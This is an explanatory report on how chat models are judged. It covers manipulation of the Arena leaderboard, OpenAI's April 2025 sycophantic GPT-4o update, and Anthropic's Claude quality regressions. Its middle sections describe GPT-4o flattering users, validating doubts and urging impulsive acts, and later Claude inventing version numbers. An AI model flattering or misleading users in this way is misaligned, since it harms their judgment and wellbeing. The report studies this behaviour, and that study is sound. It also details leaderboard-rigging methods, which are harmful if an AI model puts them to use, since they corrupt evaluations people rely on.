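The objection to the training experiment is fair but not decisive. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. That correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts, so the gain on the real site could be much smaller than 112%, though it is very unlikely to be zero.

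The organisers' reply is weakest on disclosure. They promised to "explicitly state" that providers could test several variants, which suggests the old rules had not made this clear. A company that did not know about the option could not use it, even if the Arena would have allowed it.

Some of the promised changes appear in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that September. It allows all providers to test multiple variants, subject to capacity. If a company releases a model after testing it privately, the Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. LMArena also promises a public list of retired models and a log of changes to the method. At least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models.

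Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit private testing, for instance to three variants at a time. The September policy does neither. The company sees the private results, and the Arena removes rejected variants without publishing their scores. The policy also does not define how many new votes are "enough", although the organisers had earlier mentioned 2,000 for cases where a company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

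### How easily the ranking moves

Voters could also distort the ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They did not manipulate the live site, for ethical reasons.

In strategic voting, a person who wants to promote one model votes for it whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse model. Voting in battles without the promoted model helps because its score also depends on how its rivals do against other models. With up to 10,000 extra votes, this rule lifted some models by as many as 15 places. A slower method, which recalculates the scores to find the most helpful vote in each battle, lifted some by as many as 20. Fewer than 2,000 votes were often enough to raise a model two or three places.

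The attacker needs to recognise the anonymous models. The Arena filters out answers in which a model names itself, but there are other ways to identify one. For open-weight models, the researchers calculated how likely each candidate was to produce the exact answer shown, and identified the right model with a precision above 80%. For models available only through a company's service, they compared the answer's wording with a new answer from each candidate. This was less reliable, at roughly 40–50%, but still better than chance.

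In strategic prompting, the attacker asks only questions that suit the favoured model and votes honestly for the better answer. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and prompts in Croatian moved another from 38th to 23rd. The organisers might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but the attacker could pick a less obvious specialty, such as a certain type of mathematics.

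Strategic nomination means entering extra models. If model A beats model C much more reliably than A's rivals do, adding copies of C gives A more easy wins than its rivals. Adding ten copies moved one model from 19th place to fourth, although most models gained between one and seven places. Combining nomination with prompting raised models by as many as 45 places, but only nine moved more than ten.

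The main ranking would be harder to manipulate than the simulated one because it has over 5 million votes, about 50 times as many, and the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. A gain that took 2,000 votes in the simulation would take about 100,000 in the main ranking. Smaller rankings, such as those for programming or web search, have about as many votes as the simulation, so they are much easier to manipulate.

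Removing a few carefully chosen votes can change which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or about two in a set of 57,000, was enough to change the leader. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing the leader in a set of 57,477 votes took either five removals or three reversed votes.

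These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The researchers searched for the few votes that would most disrupt the ranking if changed, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes of similar size barely affected the order. The top two models were almost tied, so a few votes could decide which came first. When the researchers required a model to overtake its neighbour by more than the margin of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. A list that showed near-ties as ties would serve readers better, but the Arena did not allow shared ranks as of March 2026, according to Hays and colleagues.

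Expert votes may be more stable. On MT-Bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written prompts, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. Huang and colleagues also found its ranking harder to change than Chatbot Arena's, and attribute this to the experts and the prompts. But a larger gap between the top models would also make the ranking harder to change, so this comparison alone does not prove that experts vote more consistently.

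The proposed defences help only partly. When Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models, the largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also suggest requiring voters to log in, looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and giving each group of similar prompts equal weight. Patient attackers could get around the login requirement and the account checks by spreading their votes over many people.

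Hays and colleagues propose a more elegant way to handle duplicate entries. Under their system, You-Rank-We-Rank, each company ranks its own models before the Arena publishes the results. If the votes produce a different order, the models that are out of order all receive the lowest score among them.

Suppose Cohere had named one of the two Aya copies as its better model. If that copy scores 1,069 and the other 1,052, both scores stand. If the scores are reversed, both copies get 1,052. Either way, Cohere's best score is that of the copy it named as better, so the other copy gives it no extra chance of a lucky result. In simulations, the system largely removed the benefit of duplicates and made the ranking more accurate. But it depends on every variant appearing publicly, so it would not stop a company from testing 27 models in private and entering only the best one.

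### Users' own tests

Many people try models on their own tasks instead of relying on a public ranking. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) call this "vibe-testing", which is similar to the informal "vibe checks" by OpenAI's experienced staff. Of the 51 volunteers they surveyed, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its test scores suggested. Respondents most often tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. Almost all judged correctness, while 59% also looked at clarity and 41% at how well an answer fitted their way of working. Only 6% were non-technical, so the survey is weak evidence about the average ChatGPT user.

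The researchers then examined whether tailoring the prompts and judging criteria to a user changes which model wins. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard programming problems as each user might phrase them. Other language models judged the answers from that user's point of view, but a correct program always beat an incorrect one.

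With the original problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, the company's much smaller open-weight model, when the judge took the beginner's point of view, but 91% when the judge took the advanced developer's. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the criteria. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the smaller model explained things like a tutor. When the prompts were rewritten to reflect the beginner's needs too, GPT-5.1's win rate from the beginner's point of view rose from 3% to 77%. Neutral rewording raised it only to 6%.

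The effect was stronger for some pairs of models than for others, and it is less certain that real people would react the same way. Six graduate students who checked a small sample of the judgments agreed with the language models 89% of the time on the original problems, but their results for the personalised ones were inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence that a single ranking can hide differences between users, but it does not show how large those differences are.

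Jung and colleagues suggest a compromise between one ranking for everybody and a private test for each person. They built a tool that uses existing votes and lets people choose the topics they care about, weight each one and see how the ranking changes. A teacher could ignore all the programming questions, for example. But the tool cannot make up for expertise the original voters lacked, and narrow topics have few votes.

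### From university project to company

The Arena raised $100 million in May 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, as CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reported. That September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Later that year it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Its annual revenue, projected from current sales, had grown from $30 million to $100 million by June.

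The company has also moved towards professional subjects. Its January announcement mentions law, medicine and scientific research, both as areas its data can cover and as fields in which it sells evaluations. Rankings for these subjects would answer part of the criticism that casual visitors cannot judge specialist answers, but only if specialists cast the votes, since people who ask legal questions, for example, are not necessarily lawyers.

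The company that runs the Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks its own customers' models. The January announcement names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Even if nobody buys a higher place, earning money from AI developers gives the company a reason to provide the private tests and data they want. Singh and colleagues had already objected that unpaid volunteers were mostly helping large businesses. The inequalities they measured came before the paid service, so its fees cannot have caused them, but fees could make them harder to remove.

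The Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that AI needs, in a statement quoted in Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. In its favour, it publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, without which Huang, Fleisig and the others would have had much less to study. But outsiders cannot see the scores of rejected private variants or who cast which votes, and they would need both to settle the arguments about fairness.

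Along with its latest funding, the company added a ranking for alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its users intend. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed tasks. These flaws are much harder for a visitor to judge than clumsy writing, because a false report of finished work can look exactly like a true one until the visitor checks the work. OpenAI's models led the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

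## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: users' approval against testers' doubts

Arena votes decide a model's rank, but a developer can also use its own customers' reactions to train a model and to decide whether to release it. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

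The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a long account of it on 2 May, and the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's messages. They could do this quickly because it needed no retraining, but changing the prompt affects a model's answers less than training does. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

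Users started complaining almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short statement after the rollback.

Twitter took 13 days to promise a change to its image cropping, while OpenAI acted in about three days. Flattery this crude is easy to spot, and users found ways to check for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who pretended to be a second person, gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or compared one ChatGPT release with another.

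After the outcry, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that was less blatantly sycophantic but still had the fault. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), Altman admitted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was one of those updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

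### What the checks showed

Before the release, OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks.

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those on behaviour, but none for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to stop the launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on expert testing | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off" |
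| A/B test | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

The two accounts differ over how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test report. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had found the flaw before launch, and its main failure was in deciding what to do about it.

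OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good results from every other evaluation, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. A week later it called this "the wrong call" and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback. A larger sample reduces only chance error, so a large group of satisfied users does not necessarily outweigh a few uneasy specialists. If people like being flattered, an A/B test with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistaken conclusion.

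A direct test for sycophancy could have settled the matter, and it was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process.

### Clicks, comparisons and complaints

Users influenced the update in three ways, first through training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

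Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the thumbs data before, after collecting it for years. The company's first statement had described such feedback as a normal part of training, so the change may have been how directly the update used it. OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between slightly different answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

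Users also influenced the update through the A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The test was a poor check on the training because it partly relied on the same ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good.

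The public complaints after release were the third influence, and the only one against the update. They were useful because people posted actual answers and explained what was wrong with them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. But the complaints came from the people most willing to speak up, so they did not prove that most users disliked the update.

Users' complaints can also bring back a sycophantic model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. It didn't retire GPT-4o permanently until February 2026. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts campaigning to keep the model.

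An even earlier warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. In praising the model, these users were in effect reporting its flaw without recognising it. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

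### Why a thumbs-up can miss weeks of harm

A user might ask a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister every evening for four weeks, and give each answer a thumbs-up because it is kind and takes her side. By the end she may have stopped speaking to her sister, who has no way to rate the answers. The company has 28 favourable ratings and no record of any harm. Even if the user regrets the break and gives the last answer a thumbs-down instead, that is one bad rating against 27 good ones, and it is attached to an answer no worse than the others.

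*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) partly supports this account. In its experiments, participants preferred and trusted answers that validated them, even though such answers made them less inclined to act for others' benefit. So an answer may have affected the judgment of the people best placed to rate it.

A longer A/B test would help only if it measured something else. If success is measured by daily return, a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot and opens it every day counts as a success. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but in either case heavy use does not show that a product benefits its users.

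Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that serious trouble can develop in conversations that the user keeps choosing to continue. They cannot be blamed on an update that lasted a few days, and they do not establish how often a chatbot causes a crisis.

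### Do people's choices reward agreement?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people tend to choose the more agreeable answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested this on three datasets of human choices: votes from Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, in which workers paid to compare answers for Anthropic chose the more helpful one; and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. They kept 41,783 examples in which the user had made some claim, and a language model scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user).

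| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Rejected answer more agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. But the researchers compared whole answers, so some of the agreeable ones may have won for other reasons, such as being clearer.

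Agreement is also often right, as when a user says something true. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

That conclusion is fair for Community Alignment but slightly too favorable to HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The gaps are small mainly because in at least 80% of pairs both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. Where only one did, people preferred it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena. On moral and interpersonal questions where the user's claim was wrong, Arena voters' preference for the more agreeable answer reached 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Arena voters judge answers to their own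 questions, so they are probably the closest of the three groups to ChatGPT users who rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

All these figures depend on automated graders that often disagreed. The researchers mainly used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then repeated the work with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured agreement between pairs of graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.39 to 0.52 on whether an answer agreed inappropriately and 0.29 to 0.41 on which of two answers was more agreeable. Results for narrow categories are therefore shaky, but the overall direction is more reliable because all three graders found a positive gap in every dataset.

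A slight preference can matter because training applies it repeatedly. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that either emphasised values such as supportiveness or favoured their opposites. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two versions grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. They chose the values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy, and they used no human clicks. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify such a tendency, but not how much the thumbs data did so at OpenAI.

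Other research suggests that preferences are not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training on a dataset of model-written answer pairs could pass on sycophancy even though the chosen answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

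These findings do not contradict OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues ask where sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI had to explain why one version was so much more sycophantic than the last. The thumbs data remain a plausible contributor, but OpenAI's account gives no results for the same update without them, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed. Even if users rewarded flattery, OpenAI decided how much weight to give their ratings, and Yang and colleagues also point out that blaming preferences shifts attention from developers to users.

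### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, including problems with personality, even when A/B test results looked good.

OpenAI kept its promise about testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that the new main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on an offline evaluation, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The A/B tests now measured sycophancy as well as users' approval. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, with the risk that a model can learn to satisfy the scorer while remaining sycophantic.

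Evidence from outside the company suggests the improvement was real. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. GPT-4o agreed inappropriately in about 28% of cases and the later GPT-5.2 in about 5%. When the researchers added a short profile of the user, the rates rose to about 46% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-5.2. The test used single answers, but the most worrying harm develops over many answers.

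OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and claims a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI gave little detail about its methods and did not commit to regular updates. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reported that the non-profit laboratory Transluce had found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence.

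Outsiders still have trouble keeping up with changes to models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT models in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, in which the same API endpoint produced opposite behaviour two months apart. The researchers argue that reliable audits need companies to be open about updates, much as OpenAI had promised in 2025.

The commercial pressure has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

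The promise to block launches faced a harder test in August 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in long simulated conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, because its online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This was a better reason than in April 2025, since the online tests measured undesirable responses rather than users' approval. But a limited online test can easily miss a rare failure, and OpenAI had again given more weight to reassuring results from live users than to a warning from another check. It said it would keep monitoring the model after launch and investigate why the two sets of results differed.

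## Complaints that Claude had got worse: real faults and rising standards

Users who complained about GPT-4o's flattery could prove their point by posting a single answer. It is harder to prove that a model has got worse, because users are comparing today's answers with ones they half remember. Their complaints alone don't show whether the product has changed or they have come to expect more of it.

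Developers do change models without changing their names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* summarises an early demonstration by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT and found that the two behaved differently on several tasks. Users who suspect a hidden change may well be right, although different answers are not always worse.

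Anthropic has twice investigated waves of complaints that its Claude models had got worse, and published its findings. Both times, users had noticed real problems that the company's own tests had missed.

### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this infrastructure, none of which changed the models themselves.

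The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

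The second bug, which began on 25 August, made some servers occasionally produce words that didn't belong in the answer. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault came from an attempt to fix another bug. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one of the likelier ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the likeliest token was sometimes left out of the draw, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors depended on irrelevant details, such as which operations had run just before,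 so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users' reports conflicted because the faults affected people unevenly. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. For example, if 1,000 people each sent ten messages and 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, about 77 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would ignore it. If all ten of a person's messages went to the same server, the same error rate would affect only eight people, but every answer they got would be bad. Those eight would be certain that Claude had got worse, while the other 992 could truthfully say it worked fine for them. The three bugs also affected different models at different times, which made the reports look like random complaints.

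Anthropic's checks before and during release included standard tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The company says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that only checks whether the finished program runs will miss a wrong step that the model later corrected, though the user may have seen it. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A test that bypasses the live system's routing cannot detect a routing error.

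Privacy rules then slowed the search, because they limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback. An engineer who saw a post about a bad answer often could not look at the answer itself. Users helped much more by pressing the thumbs-down button or typing "/bug" in Claude Code than by complaining on social media. The rules protect people who show Claude their medical questions or their employer's code, and similar concerns restrict what outside researchers may see.

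The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic could not tell them from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the rise to that day's traffic change, because the change had seemed so ordinary. They deployed the main fixes between 2 and 12 September. One of these was a rollback on the older model Opus 3, which they made because users had reported problems that matched the third bug.

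### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later the complaints returned, mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes to the product built around the model. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In force | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
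| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | It forgot things, repeated itself and used up allowances faster |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | It wrote worse code |

The first problem involved a trade-off that staff knew about but misjudged. The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts, and at "high" it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests showed that "medium" was much faster and only slightly less capable, but they didn't measure how much users would mind the loss of quality. Anthropic made "medium" the default and told users in a pop-up. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. The company eventually accepted that people would rather wait for a better answer.

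The second change introduced an ordinary bug that was unusually hard to find. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of recent conversations to make follow-up messages cheaper, and drops that copy after a period of inactivity. A user who returns later must pay to have the whole conversation processed again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. The faulty code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits.

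The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tried the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

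Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026), an independent developer, counted 11 of them open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time typing into such sessions than into new ones. Perhaps few people work that way, but those who do were mostly using sessions that had been idle.

The third change was an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, because the new Opus 4.7 was long-winded. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation, which the smaller original set had not included, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once.

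By then many users had lost patience with the company as well as the program. According to Fortune (2026), several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some complained that Anthropic's response had left them feeling "gaslit". Rajesh Jethwa, an engineering executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the explanation but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic said that users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the repairs possible, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits.

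The three changes do not explain every complaint, though. By Anthropic's own dates, none of them was in effect before 4 March or from 11 to 15 April. Anyone who noticed a decline at those times had either encountered a different fault or judged the same product more harshly.

### One user's 6,852 session files

The best-known evidence from users was an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, posted as a complaint on the programming site GitHub in early April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits it to Stella Laurenzo. As PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported, the complaint was filed from her account, and her position at the chipmaker AMD helped make it news.

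The data seem to have come from the programmer Ben Vanik, whom VibeCodeHQ describes as Laurenzo's collaborator, rather than from Laurenzo. Vanik published the same figures in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and explained that Claude, the model accused of getting worse, had written the report from his logs. So the 6,852 files record how one very heavy user worked on four projects between 30 January and 1 April.

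The simplest and most useful measure is how many files Claude read for each edit it made. This was 6.6 until 12 February but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik interrupted it more than six times as often per action. These numbers do not depend on anyone's memory, and they fit the complaint well, because a programmer who edits without reading tends to break things.

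Vanik's weekly figures fit Anthropic's dates less well. They start at 21.8 reads per edit in late January and fall to 5.2 within the period the report calls good. The ratio was 3.2 in the last full week before Anthropic's first listed change. It then halved to 1.6 by the end of March, as one might expect from the listed changes, but by then Vanik was also using Claude very differently. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but in March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. His monthly requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341, partly because he had deliberately expanded the work and partly because, by his account, Claude needed more correction.

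Another number in the report is very weak evidence that Claude got worse. Vanik wrote a script that blocked Claude from stopping early or making excuses, and according to the report it fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the script worked by matching phrases, and he added each phrase after Claude had used it, so the script may not have existed before that date.

The report's explanation was that Anthropic had cut the amount of reasoning, and that users could no longer see the cut once the company began hiding the reasoning in March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He accepted that two other changes would have affected how long the model reasoned. These were the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning.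 Adaptive thinking became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. That date matches the early fall in Vanik's figures better than anything in Anthropic's later account. It also means that much of his good period may have come from an older model.

Anthropic then learned more from a handful of complete examples than it had from the thousands of files. Another user sent Cherny the reference numbers of several bad sessions, and Cherny read five transcripts. All five had run at high effort, which ruled out the default setting as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented something, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while his colleagues investigated. One person replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had reported the sessions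 kept getting poor results. Anthropic's account of 23 April does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

The analysis therefore showed that Claude's behaviour had begun to change in one person's work before the first fault Anthropic admitted, though not why.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

In the discussion under bcherny's reply, one sceptic pointed out that people had been making the same complaint about ChatGPT since GPT-4, and suspected that the novelty had worn off and expectations had risen. Anthropic's findings show that this does not fully explain the complaints in 2026. But the explanation deserves to be taken seriously, and Arena votes can help test it.

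*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026) examined 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. These were either dated releases that the developer promised not to alter or open-weight models. The researchers left out 23 names that could refer to different models at different times. They then looked at how often voters pressed "both are bad" and fitted this equation:

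share of "both are bad" votes = α + β × months since May 2023

Each of the 2,231 pairs of models has its own α, which accounts for how good or bad the pair is, so β measures how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

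The researchers explain this with a threshold model. A voter sees two answers of quality q_a and q_b, picks the better one if it meets the voter's standard, r, and otherwise rejects both. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a standard of 4 picks the first answer, while a voter with a standard of 7 rejects both, even though they agree that the first is better. So a rising standard can produce more rejections without changing the ranking.

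The votes show this pattern, at least in 2024, when people cast 92% of them. Between January and August of that year, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend. That share had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes, so the claim that the ranking held steady relies on the 2024 data.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so a shift from early enthusiasts to sceptics does not fully explain the rise. Among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. It rose by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, though that figure comes from only 11,642 votes. The later newcomers arrived, the stricter they were from their first vote. Seeing a strong model did not make voters harsher on the next pair, so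 standards seem to rise slowly, with long experience.

Answers might have become worse even if the models had not changed. The rise persisted, at 1.30 points a month, for easy single questions in English, which suggests that harder questions did not cause it. It also persisted between changes to the website. Poor hosting is harder to rule out. The bugs of August 2025 degraded models whose versions had not changed, and the study's main check, whether answers kept the same length, would not catch an occasional wrong token. However, the rise appeared in 17 of the 18 models with the most votes, which came from rival companies and open projects. For hosting to explain this, faults would have had to worsen at a similar pace across all 17.

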